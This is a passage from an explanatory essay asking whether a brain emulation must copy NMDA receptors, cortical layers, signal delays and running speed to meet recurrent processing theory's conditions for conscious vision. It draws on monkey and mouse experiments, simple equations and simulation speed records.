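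*The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning* (2025), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, concludes that conscious perception depends on recurrent processing, which relies on NMDA receptors. The memantine results are too weak to support this conclusion. They suggest that NMDA receptors influence a signal associated with feedback. But if blocking the receptors strengthens that signal and leaves perception unchanged, the result can't show that the signal or perception depends on them.

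### Which connections use which receptors?

Drug experiments don't reveal how the two receptors are distributed among connections. Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues inferred the distribution from a model of 40 areas of macaque cortex in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025). Each area contains two groups of excitatory neurons and one group of inhibitory neurons, and the strengths of the connections between areas come from anatomical tracing. The team, which includes Dehaene, built the model to simulate the ignition that the workspace theory predicts. A brief input to V1 either dies away or sets off lasting activity in frontal and parietal areas, and the lasting activity counts as detecting the stimulus.

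The anatomical data don't show which receptors are involved, so the researchers tried many combinations. With some, activity died out everywhere, and with others it persisted across the whole cortex, including the sensory areas. For activity to persist only in the higher areas, as the researchers wanted, feedforward signals had to act mainly on excitatory neurons, through AMPA receptors, and feedback had to act on both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with a larger share of NMDA receptors. A separate search for settings that made activity spread at a realistic speed found much the same settings.

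Even so, feedback in the model relies heavily on AMPA receptors. The researchers cut every connection between areas except one from LIP, a parietal area, to V2, and briefly stimulated LIP. The AMPA current in V2 peaked at more than five times the NMDA current. The peaks understate the importance of NMDA receptors because their current lasts longer. With Roth and van Rossum's decay times, an NMDA current with a fifth of the AMPA peak would deliver about three times as much charge. Both receptors could therefore matter to the same feedback connection, and an emulation that assigned one receptor to each direction would be too simple.

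The model also predicts that the share of NMDA receptors falls from sensory areas to higher ones, and measurements from 109 regions of macaque cortex confirmed this. But those measurements combine all the synapses in a region. Klatzmann and colleagues know of no experiment that has compared the receptors at feedforward, feedback and local connections.

The model provides limited evidence about Lamme's theory. Its V1 responds almost identically to stimuli the model detects and stimuli it misses, and the NMDA receptors matter mainly for sustaining activity in the higher areas, which is Lamme's stage 4, not stage 3. The model does show that the mix of receptors can change what a network does. When NMDA receptors carried 20% of the excitation within each area, frontal and parietal neurons fired at an unrealistic 173 spikes per second. At 80%, they fired at about 40. When NMDA receptors carried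 all of it, the network could no longer switch between low and sustained high activity.

### The molecule or what it does?

On the functional reading, an emulation has to keep only the receptor's effect on the loop. The most important part of this effect may be that feedback amplifies activity without creating it. A much simpler rule can reproduce that. Let D be the drive that a V1 neuron receives from the stimulus, F the feedback and β the strength of the feedback. Here are two possible rules for the neuron's response R:

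R = D + βF

R = D(1 + βF)

Under the first rule, strong feedback makes a neuron respond even when the stimulus provides no drive, whereas under the second the response is zero whenever D is zero. The second rule therefore gives V1 roughly the selectivity that the magnesium block provides, without including receptors. It also omits the slow decay of the current and the weak responses of neurons with little drive. If an emulation that used this rule organised scenes as the cortex does, the functional reading would give no reason to add NMDA receptors. If it didn't, the builders would have to restore whichever of the missing properties made the difference.

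Including the receptor's basic properties is fairly easy, at least in a spiking model. NEST Simulator, a program for simulating networks of neurons, lets users set the decay times of AMPA and NMDA currents (2 and 100 ms in one of its neuron models) and the magnesium concentration. Getting the voltage right is harder. A point neuron has one voltage for the whole cell, whereas a real NMDA receptor responds to the voltage of the membrane around it. An active synapse on a thin dendrite can change that local voltage considerably. A real neuron might therefore unblock the channels on one branch while those on other branches stay blocked, which a point neuron cannot do.

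The causal-structure reading doesn't require the molecule either, but it does require a physical counterpart to what the molecule does. A signal from the higher area must act on a component in the lower area, and the state of that component must affect how strongly it responds. In an ordinary computer, the fraction u(V) is just a number the processor calculates. But engineers have built most of the synapse models that Roth and van Rossum describe into hardware, including analogue chips. On such a chip, one voltage could physically control how much current a feedback signal produces, without glutamate or magnesium. This might satisfy the causal-structure reading if the chip's components also formed the right loops.

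On the weaker biological reading, an emulation would have to simulate the receptor's kinetics and voltage dependence, even if a simpler rule produced the same spikes. On the stronger reading, no simulation would be enough. The drug studies provide little support for either, because a drug that blocks the receptor also changes the activity of the loop. To show that the molecule itself matters, researchers would have to block it, restore the same currents in some other way and find that the experience had disappeared. Even this might not work, because if the restored currents produced the same spikes, a person would give the same reports whether or not she still had the experience.

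The evidence therefore favours copying the receptor's speed and voltage dependence as a precaution, but it gives no good reason to think that experience depends on the protein itself.

### Receptors and plasticity

NMDA receptors also help synapses change. An open NMDA channel lets in calcium, which can set off chemical reactions that strengthen or weaken the synapse. Because the channel needs both glutamate from the sending neuron and depolarisation of the receiving neuron, it detects when the two are active together. The simple learning rule detects this by multiplying the two neurons' activities.

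A builder can copy the electrical function of NMDA receptors without their role in plasticity, for example by using the magnesium formula but freezing synaptic strengths. An emulation could also have the plasticity alone if it applied the learning rule without including NMDA receptors.

The experiments on vision mostly concern the electrical function. Figure-ground modulation spreads across the figure within about 120 ms of a picture's appearance, which is probably too soon for lasting synaptic changes to have produced it. Noorman and colleagues also checked whether memantine had altered learning during their experiments by dividing the sessions into four parts, and found no sign that detection of the triangle changed differently under memantine and placebo. Learning may have helped to form the loops earlier in life, but an emulation that copied an adult's connections would already contain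 the results of that learning.

On the functional reading, plasticity is necessary only if learning is part of the function that produces experience. Even if learning is one function of conscious vision, as Lamme suggests, a system might still have experiences when it isn't learning. The causal-structure reading doesn't by itself require the loops to cause lasting changes, although plasticity may help its defenders answer the unfolding argument.

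An emulation must copy NMDA receptors only if recurrent processing theory is read as a biological theory that specifically requires NMDA-dependent plasticity. It would then need to represent calcium and its effects on synapses, which the magnesium formula doesn't include.

This requirement has an odd consequence, even if it demands only the calcium signal that starts a synaptic change and not the change itself. Suppose two emulations with frozen synapses start in the same state and receive the same picture, but only the first calculates the calcium. In a model of this kind, calcium affects only synaptic change, so the two emulations process the picture identically. Yet under the requirement, only the first could experience it. A defender would have to explain how calcium could determine whether an emulation experiences the picture without affecting how it processes the picture.

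## Must feedback reach the same cortical layers?

The effect of a feedback signal depends on where it arrives and which receptors it acts through. The cortex has six layers, and feedforward and feedback axons mostly end in different ones. An emulation that ignored the layers could include every connection between visual areas and still deliver feedback to the wrong neurons.

### How the layers are wired

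Anatomists number the layers from the surface inwards. Layer 1 has few cell bodies and consists mostly of axons and dendrites. Layers 2 and 3 are the upper layers, layer 4 is the main input layer, and layers 5 and 6 are the deep layers. Many pyramidal cells in layer 5 have a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches layer 1. An axon that ends in layer 1 can therefore act on a cell whose body lies about a millimetre below.

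In the early visual areas of monkeys, feedforward axons start mostly in the upper layers and end in layer 4 of the next area. Feedback axons start mostly in the deep layers and end mainly above and below layer 4. According to *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* (Petro, Vizioli and Muckli, 2014), V2 supplies most of the feedback to V1, through axons that end in layers 1, 2 and 5.

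Anatomists use the starting layers to work out which of two areas is higher. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, injected dyes into 11 areas of macaque cortex. Axon endings took up the dye, which travelled back to the cell bodies over the next 10 to 13 days. The researchers then counted the labelled cells in every area that projects to the injected one:

upper-layer share = S / (S + I)

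Here S is the number of labelled cells in the upper layers and I is the number in the deep layers. A share near 100% indicates a feedforward projection, and a share near 0% indicates feedback.

| Projection | Share of cells in the upper layers |
|---|---|
| V1 to V4 | 98% |
| V1 to V2 | 74% |
| V3 to V4 | 66% |
| V2 to V1 | 42% |
| V4 to V1 | 30% |
| V3 to V1 | 7% |

Of the V2 cells that send feedback to V1, 42% are in the upper layers. An emulation in which feedback started only in the deep layers would leave out a large part of this pathway.

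The upper-layer share is also an imperfect measure of how far apart two areas are. The values for V1 suggest that V3 is much further above V1 than V4 is, but V3's projection to V4 is feedforward, which puts V3 below V4. Markov and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to find the ranking that best predicts all the shares together. Shares measured from V2 and V4 agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but those measured from V2 and 7A, a parietal area, did not agree at all. The wiring rule works best for the early visual areas, which matter most to Lamme's theory.

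The rule is less strict in mice. Their feedforward axons spread over several layers instead of concentrating in layer 4, so an emulation of mouse cortex shouldn't simply copy the monkey's wiring.

### Recordings at different depths

Self, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct Roles of the Cortical Layers of Area V1 in Figure-Ground Segregation*, recorded neurons' firing and synaptic currents in all the layers of V1 at once while monkeys looked for a figure. The response began at 40 ms in layers 4 and 6, where axons from the thalamus end. At about 70 ms, the edges of the figure produced stronger activity in the upper part of layer 4 and the layers above it. About 30 ms later, synaptic input arrived in layers 1, 2 and 5, and the extra firing spread across the whole figure.

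This sequence fits the lesion experiment in which monkeys without V3 and higher areas lost filling-in but kept the response to edges. The later input could still have come from horizontal axons, which also end mostly outside layer 4. But the recordings separate two processes that a single electrode at one depth would register only as more firing.

van Kerkoerle, Self and Roelfsema (2017), in *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory*, asked whether such signals need a picture at all. Two monkeys saw several curves and had to find the one that led from the centre of the screen to a target. In one version of the task the curves stayed on the screen. In the other they disappeared after 150 ms, and the monkeys had to trace them from memory during a delay of 600 ms. The line inside the neurons' receptive fields was the same whether it belonged to the correct curve or to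 a distractor.

V1 neurons fired more for the correct curve in both versions. The difference was present in layer 4 but larger in the upper and deep layers, and this pattern was statistically reliable in both animals. The extra synaptic input arrived in the upper layers and layer 5. It was about as large without the curves as with them, but firing increased more when the curves were visible. The same feedback therefore had more effect on neurons that the eyes were already driving, as one would expect if feedback mainly modulates activity.

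A patterned mask abolished the memory signal, but the signal returned about 200 ms after the mask disappeared. Higher areas probably stored the memory and restored the signal in V1. But as van Kerkoerle and colleagues acknowledge, recordings alone can't establish that the signals were feedback.

Some researchers have tried to identify feedback by its rhythm instead. A 2014 study led by van Kerkoerle, summarised in the review *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, measured rhythmic voltage changes in V1 and V4 of monkeys doing a figure-ground task. Fast gamma rhythms spread from layer 4 of V1 to the layers above and below, and were stronger when the neurons' receptive fields lay on the figure. Slower alpha rhythms came from layers 1, 2 and 5, where feedback arrives. *Visual evoked feedforward–feedback traveling waves organize neural activity across the cortical hierarchy*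 reports a similar division in mice, with fast waves beginning in layer 4 of V1 and slow waves in the upper layers of higher areas.

The division doesn't hold everywhere. *Stimulus dependence of directed information exchange between cortical layers in macaque V1* (Gieselmann, Thiele and van Rossum, 2022) reports strong gamma rhythms arising in layer 5 in response to large stimuli, which should engage more feedback. The source of alpha rhythms also differs between visual areas. An emulation with the usual rhythms in the usual layers would resemble cortex in one more respect, but the rhythms wouldn't show that its feedback worked properly.

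Evidence from people is less precise because brain scans measure changes in blood flow, and veins carrying blood from the deep layers towards the surface blur the differences between depths. Kok and colleagues (2016), in *Selective Activation of the Deep Layers of the Human Primary Visual Cortex by Top-Down Feedback*, scanned people as they looked at Kanizsa figures. Real stimuli activated all the layers of V1, but the illusory shape activated only the deep ones. In another imaging study, cited by van Kerkoerle and colleagues, the surrounding scene most strongly influenced the upper layers in a part of V1 that received no visual input. Both results fit feedback that ends outside layer 4, but they differ on which of the other layers matter. Marquardt (2020) points out that only a few animal recordings have tested the same prediction for the perception of surfaces.

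Feedback can also affect layer 4 indirectly. In *Dependence of contextual modulation in macaque V1 on interlaminar signal flow*, Zhu studied neurons that respond differently to the same edge depending on which side the object is on. Of 621 V1 neurons, 133 did this, and they were about as common in the main input layer (23%) as elsewhere (17% to 28%). The effect was stronger when more of the signalling between layers ran to the input layer from the layers where feedback and horizontal axons end. The monkeys were anaesthetised, so this is another case of figure-related activity in V1 that doesn't require an awake animal.

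In V4, attention raises firing more in layer 4 than in the other layers, the reverse of the pattern in V1, according to *Paying Attention to the Cortical Layers* (2017). Perhaps this is because attention has already strengthened the signals that V4's layer 4 receives from V1 and V2. Either way, a builder can't infer where feedback arrives just from where its effects are largest.

### Which cells does feedback contact?

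Each layer contains several kinds of neuron, and feedback doesn't contact them all equally. Petro and colleagues report that in layers 2 and 3 of mouse V1, feedback excites pyramidal cells and inhibitory PV cells by similar amounts. Feedforward axons excite PV cells substantially more than they excite pyramidal cells. In layers 5 and 6, feedback in mice connects more strongly to cells that project back to the area it came from, so two cells in different areas can excite each other directly. These pairs are a very literal version of the loop in Lamme's theory, and an emulation that connected areas at random would contain fewer of them.

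Feedback can also increase a neuron's firing without exciting it directly, by acting through VIP cells as in the figure-ground experiments on mice. Wagatsuma, Shimomura and Nobukawa (2022), in *Disinhibitory circuit mediated by connections from vasoactive intestinal polypeptide to somatostatin interneurons*, built a small spiking model of this mechanism in V2. In the model, feedback from V4 excites only the VIP cells. These inhibit the somatostatin cells, which then inhibit the excitatory neurons less. Increasing the feedback made the excitatory neurons fire more but less synchronously, as in recordings from monkeys attending to an object.

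In this model, the excitatory neurons receive excitation only from the visual stimulus, so removing inhibition can't make them fire without one, however strong the feedback is. The circuit protects against false signals in much the same way as the magnesium block in NMDA receptors, but through a different mechanism. An emulation could lose this protection if it replaced the whole chain with a single excitatory connection from V4 to V2.

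The most detailed map of such connections comes from the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that Zanichelli and colleagues mention. For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in V1 and three higher visual areas while a mouse watched natural and artificial scenes. The team then reconstructed the same tissue from electron microscope images, which showed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Researchers could therefore compare what a neuron responds to with which neurons it contacts.

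Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses preferentially connect to each other within and between layers and areas, including through feedback connections from higher areas to V1. They also trained artificial recurrent networks on a simple classification task, and the networks developed a similar pattern. Removing connections between similar units harmed performance more than removing connections at random.

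To mark the lines that belong to a figure, feedback must reach the neurons that respond to those lines. Feedback that reached the right layer but random cells within it might strengthen figure and background alike. The specificity that Ding and colleagues found may therefore matter more to perceptual organisation than the choice of layer. Their evidence is limited because it comes from one mouse, researchers had corrected the automatic tracing for only some of the neurons, and many long axons run beyond the edges of the sample.

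The same tissue also contains inhibitory cells that specialise in contacting other inhibitory cells. *Inhibitory specificity from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* mapped more than 70,000 synapses among 1,352 cells and identified a class that targets basket cells, which inhibit pyramidal cells close to the cell body. These cells may give the cortex another way to release pyramidal cells from inhibition, although the census doesn't show that feedback uses it.

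### Moving all the feedback to layer 4

Suppose a builder takes a working emulation of visual cortex with separate layers and redirects all the feedback V1 receives into its layer 4, without changing the number of feedback synapses or their total strength. A diagram showing only the areas and the connections between them would look the same.

The change could still be large, because layer 4 spreads activity very effectively. In *Laminar circuit organization and response modulation in mouse visual cortex*, Olivas, Quintanar-Zilinskas and colleagues (2012) stimulated single layers in slices of mouse V1 by releasing glutamate with a laser, and used a dye to see how far the activity spread.

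| Stimulated layer | Average area activated, in image pixels |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | 168 |
| Layer 4 | 569 |
| Layer 5 | 222 |
| Layer 6 | 98 |

By this measure, activity that starts in layer 4 spreads more than twice as far as activity that starts anywhere else. There is also a great deal of feedback to redirect. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues cite a count in which about 95% of V1's external connections come from higher visual areas and only about 1% from the thalamus. The thalamic connections must be very effective for their number, since they start the whole response. If the redirected synapses became even partly as effective, feedback alone might make V1 neurons fire.

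The two simple rules from the discussion of NMDA receptors illustrate a possible consequence. As before, D is the drive from the stimulus, F is the feedback and R is V1's response. In the original emulation, feedback multiplies the drive, so R = D(1 + βF). In the altered emulation, feedback adds to the drive, so R = D + F.

Now let the feedback have two sources. One part is V1's own signal returning from higher areas, gR, where g is less than 1. The other part, M, comes from something the higher areas are remembering or imagining. So F = M + gR, and the altered emulation settles at:

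R = (D + M) / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, a visible line with D = 10 and no memory signal gives a response of 20, and so does an imagined line with M = 10 and no stimulus. Because D and M enter the formula only as a sum, it is impossible to tell from V1's response whether it came from the eyes or from memory. But in the original emulation, the imagined line would produce no response.

Real cortex lies between these extremes. In the curve-tracing task, remembered curves raised V1's firing, but less than visible ones did. Petro and colleagues describe stronger cases, such as mice whose V1 neurons responded about as much when the mice ran in complete darkness as when they saw striped patterns. V1 can evidently be active without visual input, so the multiplying rule is too strict.

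In normal cortex, seeing and remembering still produce different patterns across the layers. A picture activates layer 4 first, while a memory acts mainly above and below it. Other parts of the brain might use this difference, or its effect on V1's output, to distinguish seeing from imagining. Redirecting the feedback would remove most of the difference. Higher areas would receive their own predictions back as sensory signals and might then strengthen them further. If g reached 1, the simple model would have no stable response. The altered emulation might behave as if it were hallucinating, and on Lamme's view it might really experience what it seemed to see.

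None of this is certain. If the redirected synapses kept a large share of NMDA receptors, they would still have little effect on resting neurons. If they contacted PV cells as strongly as feedforward axons do, the extra inhibition might cancel much of the extra excitation. The slice experiment also stimulated whole groups of cells at once, which differs from adding synapses to them. Finding out would require running both versions of the emulation.

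### Do the layers matter in themselves?

The altered emulation would still have loops between V1 and the higher areas. It might also separate figures from their background, since extra excitation in layer 4 could raise firing across a figure. On the functional reading, moving the feedback could therefore change what the emulation experiences without removing its experience. The change would be more serious if the loops became unstable or stopped organising the scene.

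The causal-structure reading doesn't treat layers as special either, because physical parts can act on one another in loops at any depth in the tissue. Someone who holds the biological reading could add layered cortex to the required mechanisms, but none of these experiments supports that. *Conscious birds* applies Lamme's theory to animals whose brains lack a six-layered cortex, which would make little sense if the layers were essential.

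A builder could therefore put all of V1's neurons in one unlayered list, as long as each kept its own inputs, outputs and cell type. In a brain, the layers help to sort these connections. A model with one excitatory and one inhibitory population per area usually can't separate the targets of feedback from those of feedforward input, although it might imitate the result with a multiplying rule like the one above.

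Apical dendrites are harder to replace. When feedback reaches the top of a layer 5 cell as feedforward input reaches its body, the two inputs together can turn a single spike into a burst of two to four spikes within 10 ms, according to Petro and colleagues. A point-neuron model would need a special rule to reproduce the burst. On the functional reading of Lamme's theory, that rule would be enough if the loops then organised scenes in the same way. Under theories that tie experience to the apical dendrites themselves, the model would need more cellular detail.

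## Do signal delays and running speed matter?

Feedback can reach the right cells in the right layer but arrive at the wrong time. Timing in an emulation can refer to either model time or clock time. Model time is the time that passes in the emulated brain, so a signal that takes 10 ms in the cortex should take 10 ms of model time. Clock time is how long the computer takes to calculate those 10 ms, which might be a fraction of a millisecond or several seconds. Errors in model time can change what the emulation does, but whether clock time matters is mostly a philosophical question.

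### How fast do signals cross the cortex?

In 2001, Girard, Hupé and Bullier measured axons between V1 and V2 in monkeys and found that feedforward and feedback axons conduct at similar speeds. Dugué and Chavane (2025), in *Traveling waves across scales*, put the speed at 1 to 7 metres per second, with a conduction delay of about 1 ms from V1 to V2 and 1.5 ms back. Horizontal axons within V1 lack the fatty sheath that speeds up conduction, and carry signals at only 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second.

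At these speeds, the 20 mm that Lamme thinks figure-ground information must cross takes very different times by the two routes.

| Route | Speed | Time to cover 20 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Axons between V1 and V2 | 1 to 7 m/s | 3 to 20 ms |
| Horizontal axons within V1 | 0.1 to 0.5 m/s | 40 to 200 ms |

A real signal would probably not cross 20 mm by horizontal axons alone. Dugué and Chavane report that these axons reach about 6 mm, and over longer distances they usually don't make the receiving neuron fire, so it can't pass the signal on. The signal can take a faster route through a higher area. Axons from separate parts of V1 converge on the same neurons there, and feedback axons spread back out over V1. A round trip through V2 takes only about 2.5 ms of travel along axons.

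*Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation* argues from the slowness of horizontal axons that feedback produces the later part of the figure-ground response. It also reports a gap between two periods when disturbing the early visual cortex had an effect. This gap fits a signal that leaves V1 and returns better than one that spreads slowly across it, though the study doesn't draw a firm conclusion. Speed alone doesn't rule out the horizontal route, because the fastest horizontal axons would cover 20 mm in 40 ms, and filling-in starts about 80 ms after V1's first response.

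An emulation of a mouse needs different numbers. *In Vivo Voltage-Sensitive Dye Study of Lateral Spreading of Cortical Activity* measured activity spreading through mouse V1 at 0.05 to 0.15 metres per second, or 7 to 20 ms per millimetre.

Axons account for only a small part of the total delay, however. V2 starts to respond about 20 ms after V1, although the signal takes only 1 ms to travel between them. Most of the rest is the time neurons take to build up a response. Modellers describe this with a time constant, the time an area needs to complete about 63% of its response to a change in input. Dugué and Chavane list time constants of 25 to 34 ms for V1 and 64 to 77 ms for the motion area V5. In their simple model of the visual areas, time constants and repeated loops made activity advance up to 16 times more slowly than signals travel along axons. An emulation with exact conduction delays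 but the wrong time constants would therefore still get the timing badly wrong.

### A loop between two areas

A small example shows what delays do. Area 1 receives an input of 1 from the eyes plus 0.5 times the activity of area 2. Area 2 receives 0.8 times the activity of area 1. Each path takes 10 ms, and for now both areas respond instantly to whatever arrives:

A1(t) = 1 + 0.5 · A2(t − 10)

A2(t) = 0.8 · A1(t − 10)

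Substituting the second rule into the first gives A1(t) = 1 + 0.4 · A1(t − 20). Area 1 therefore receives its own earlier activity back after 20 ms, at 40% strength.

| Time since the input began | Area 1 with feedback | Area 1 without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 20 ms | 1.4 | 1 |
| 40 ms | 1.56 | 1 |
| 60 ms | 1.62 | 1 |
| Eventually | 1.67 | 1 |

The limit is the value of A1 that satisfies A1 = 1 + 0.4 · A1, which is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. For the first 20 ms, a recording from area 1 would be the same with or without the feedback connection. The activity that feedback adds after that is a crude counterpart of figure-ground modulation.

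### Why changing every delay equally makes no difference

If both paths took 100 ms instead of 10, area 1 would reach 1.4 after 200 ms and 1.56 after 400 ms. It would pass through the same values in the same order, ten times as slowly.

The same is true when the areas have time constants. Let τ be the time constant of area 1, I its input and d the delay on each path:

τ · dA1/dt = −A1(t) + I(t) + 0.5 · A2(t − d)

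Now stretch the activity of both areas by a factor k, so that B1(t) = A1(t/k) and B2(t) = A2(t/k). The stretched activity changes k times as slowly, which a time constant k times as long exactly offsets:

kτ · dB1/dt = −B1(t) + I(t/k) + 0.5 · B2(t − kd)

This is the original equation with a time constant of kτ, a delay of kd and an input that changes k times as slowly. The equation for area 2 works the same way. Multiplying every duration by k therefore only stretches the curve.

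"Every duration" includes the decay of NMDA currents, the learning speed of synapses and how long the picture stays on the screen. If a builder scales everything except one of these, the relative timing changes. Running an unaltered program on a slower computer doesn't change the relative timing, because all the durations in the model keep their values and the run just takes longer in real time.

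### What happens when only the delays change?

Suppose a picture appears for 50 ms and a modeller has mistakenly set the feedback delay to 200 ms. Feedback first reaches area 1 after 210 ms, which is 160 ms after the picture disappears. If feedback can only amplify the activity of neurons that the stimulus is already driving, as the magnesium block in NMDA receptors tends to ensure, it arrives too late to amplify anything. The emulation then shows no late response to the figure, even though every connection is present and has the right strength.

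Delays can also make a loop unstable. Dugué and Chavane note that delayed feedback sometimes turns a single response into an oscillation. Suppose feedback inhibits area 1, so that area 1 receives 1 minus 2.5 times area 2's activity, and area 1 has a time constant of 20 ms. With a 10 ms delay on each path, area 1's activity swings up and down a few times and settles at one third. With 20 ms on each path, the inhibition arrives so late that it pushes activity down when it is already falling. The swings then grow until something limits them, such as the fact that firing rates can't go below zero.

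This loop settles only if its total delay is less than about 1.21 times the time constant, or 24 ms. Doubling the total delay from 20 ms to 40 ms therefore stops it from settling. Doubling the time constant as well raises the limit to 48 ms, so the loop settles again, but half as fast.

The wrong delays can also disturb the order of the feedforward sweep and the feedback. Suppose a third area receives signals from area 2 after 10 ms. With the original excitatory loop, area 3 first responds at 20 ms, just as area 1 receives its first feedback. If the delays between areas 1 and 2 are cut to 1 ms each, area 3 first responds at 11 ms, when areas 1 and 2 have already completed five loops and area 1 has reached 1.66. Local recurrence is nearly over before the sweep reaches area 3. Lamme separates unconscious from conscious processing partly by this order, so a test of his theory on such an emulation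 would have no purely feedforward period to compare with a recurrent one.

### Time steps, pauses and the outside world

Most large spiking simulations advance in small time steps. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews a standard test for such simulations, a model of the roughly 77,000 neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex. Simulators must update this model at least every 0.1 ms of model time. With 1 ms steps, a simulator would have to round the 1.5 ms delay from V2 to V1 to 1 or 2 ms, an error of a third. Steps of 25 ms would make the 20 ms loop take at least 50 ms if each area could respond only to the other's activity at the previous step.

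Builders also have a practical reason to set the shortest delays too long. A large simulation divides its neurons among many processors, which must exchange spikes before any spike is due to arrive. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the shortest delay in the model sets how long each processor can work alone. If that delay is 0.1 ms, the processors must exchange spikes 10,000 times for each second of model time. Raising it to 1 ms would cut this to 1,000 and could speed up the run, but signals on the shortest connections would take ten times as long to arrive.

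Pauses are harmless by comparison. If an operator stopped the two-area program when area 1 stood at 1.4 and restarted it a week later, the next value would still be 1.56. The speed can also vary during a run without pauses. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a model of the fruit fly brain on a neuromorphic chip, one whose design is inspired by the nervous system. The model ran 3 to 350 times faster than a conventional simulation, with the greatest advantage when few neurons were firing. On hardware like this, an emulation might slow down while responding to a picture that set off a burst of activity.

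Running speed affects behaviour once the emulation has a camera or a robot body, because events in the outside world still happen at their normal speed. For an emulation that runs 32 times slower than real time, a 50 ms flash lasts under 2 ms of model time, perhaps too short to produce a response. For one that runs 22.7 times faster, each frame from a 60-frame-per-second camera lasts almost 380 ms, so it would receive a series of still images instead of smooth movement. A simulated environment avoids the problem because the computer can run it at the same speed as the emulated brain.

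### How fast do current simulations run?

Researchers compare simulation speeds using the real-time factor, which Senk and colleagues define as clock time divided by model time. A factor of 1 means the simulation runs in real time, and a lower factor means it runs faster.

When the model of one square millimetre of cortex first appeared in 2014, a second of its activity took several minutes to compute. SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine designed for steps of 1 ms, at first had to run 20 times slower than real time to handle steps of 0.1 ms. It reached real time a year later. In 2023, neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips, ran the model 20 times faster than real time.

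Schöfmann and colleagues raised the speed record to 22.7 times real time in October 2026, using four Graphcore processors built for machine learning, which spend less time fetching data because they keep memory next to each computing core. With eight processors the speed fell to at most 15.6 times real time, because this model does so little calculation per neuron that keeping its data close together matters more than extra computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues also identify memory and the links between processors, rather than raw computing power, as the main hardware limits on emulating mammals.

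Models with more biological detail run much more slowly. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) announced a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model represents each neuron's branches as well as its cell body. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told the news site GeekWire that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds. He said such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

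| Simulation | Clock time for 1 s of model time | Clock time for one 20 ms loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Up to 32 s | Up to 640 ms |
| Square millimetre on SpiNNaker, 2018 | 20 s | 400 ms |
| Square millimetre on SpiNNaker, 2019 | 1 s | 20 ms |
| Square millimetre on a graphics processor, 2023 | 0.27 s | 5.4 ms |
| Square millimetre on neuroAIx, 2023 | 0.05 s | 1 ms |
| Square millimetre on Graphcore processors, 2026 | 0.044 s | 0.9 ms |

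The last column shows how long a 20 ms loop would take at each speed, whether or not the model contains one. The fastest run in the table is more than 700 times as fast as the slowest. Much of that gap exists because the fastest run used a small model with very simple neurons and the slowest used a large one with detailed neurons, so the table doesn't show that an emulation of a whole visual system could already run at 20 times real time. Schöfmann and colleagues report that modellers hope to reach 100 times real time, mainly so that they can study learning over hours or days of model time.

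### Does experience need a minimum duration?

If recurrent processing theory is about the pattern of exchanges between cortical areas, an emulation's running speed doesn't affect whether it has experiences. But if Lamme's proposal about extent in space and time refers to time measured by an external clock, a fast emulation might finish its processing too soon to experience anything.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that experience requires a minimum amount of clock time. In the flash-suppression experiments, the brain combined unseen movements over 100 ms but not 400 ms, which could be taken to mean that experience requires 400 ms of processing. But the experiments all involved brains running at their normal speed, in which a longer time also allows more exchanges. On an estimate of 20 ms per loop, 100 ms allows five exchanges and 400 ms allows twenty. If 400 ms of clock time were required,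 an emulation running at 22.7 times real time would go through 400 ms of model time in under 18 ms, and so would have no experience of a scene that it organised exactly as a brain does. A clock minimum also couldn't replace the requirement for recurrence, because at the speed of the Fugaku run a feedforward sweep of 100 ms would last 3.2 seconds and still contain no feedback.

Fast animals also count against a minimum set in clock time. Mogensen's 2025 philosophy article *Welfare and Felt Duration* describes assassin flies that process an image and prepare an action within 6 to 9 ms. Human photoreceptors need 30 to 60 ms to begin signalling. The fly's whole hunt takes about a quarter of a second. Nobody knows whether flies experience anything, but Lamme allows that insects might, and a 400 ms minimum would rule out any experience short enough to fit within the hunt.

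A direct test would be to slow a whole human brain uniformly and check whether its experiences survived. Cooling slows axons and receptors by different factors, so it would alter the brain's dynamics as well as its speed. Even if the slowing were uniform, the person would give the same reports, only later, so the reports could not show whether the experiences had survived.

It is therefore more reasonable to interpret Lamme's proposal as saying that experience needs enough successive exchanges over enough of the visual cortex, which happens to take a few hundred milliseconds in brains. The functional and causal-structure readings fit this, since neither the steps of a computation nor a physical loop has to run at a particular speed. The weaker biological reading also fits, because a simulated NMDA current decays in model time, but the stronger biological reading excludes software at any speed.

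### Does a faster emulation have more experience per hour?

Suppose an emulation is in pain and its operators leave it running for an hour. It goes through almost 23 hours of model time if it runs at 22.7 times real time, but less than two minutes at the speed of the Fugaku run. Many people find it natural to measure the pain by the time that passes for the emulation. On this view, the amount of experience is clock time multiplied by speed, so very fast emulations could have enormous moral weight. Mogensen notes that electronic circuits can signal millions of times faster than neurons, so an emulated person might live through many lifetimes in a few hours.

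Mogensen doubts that subjective time matters in itself. He separates judged duration, a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, how long an experience feels. Judged duration can't be what matters, because someone in pain for six minutes who believes it was five is no better off for her mistake. He then asks what felt duration could consist in, to find out whether it matters.

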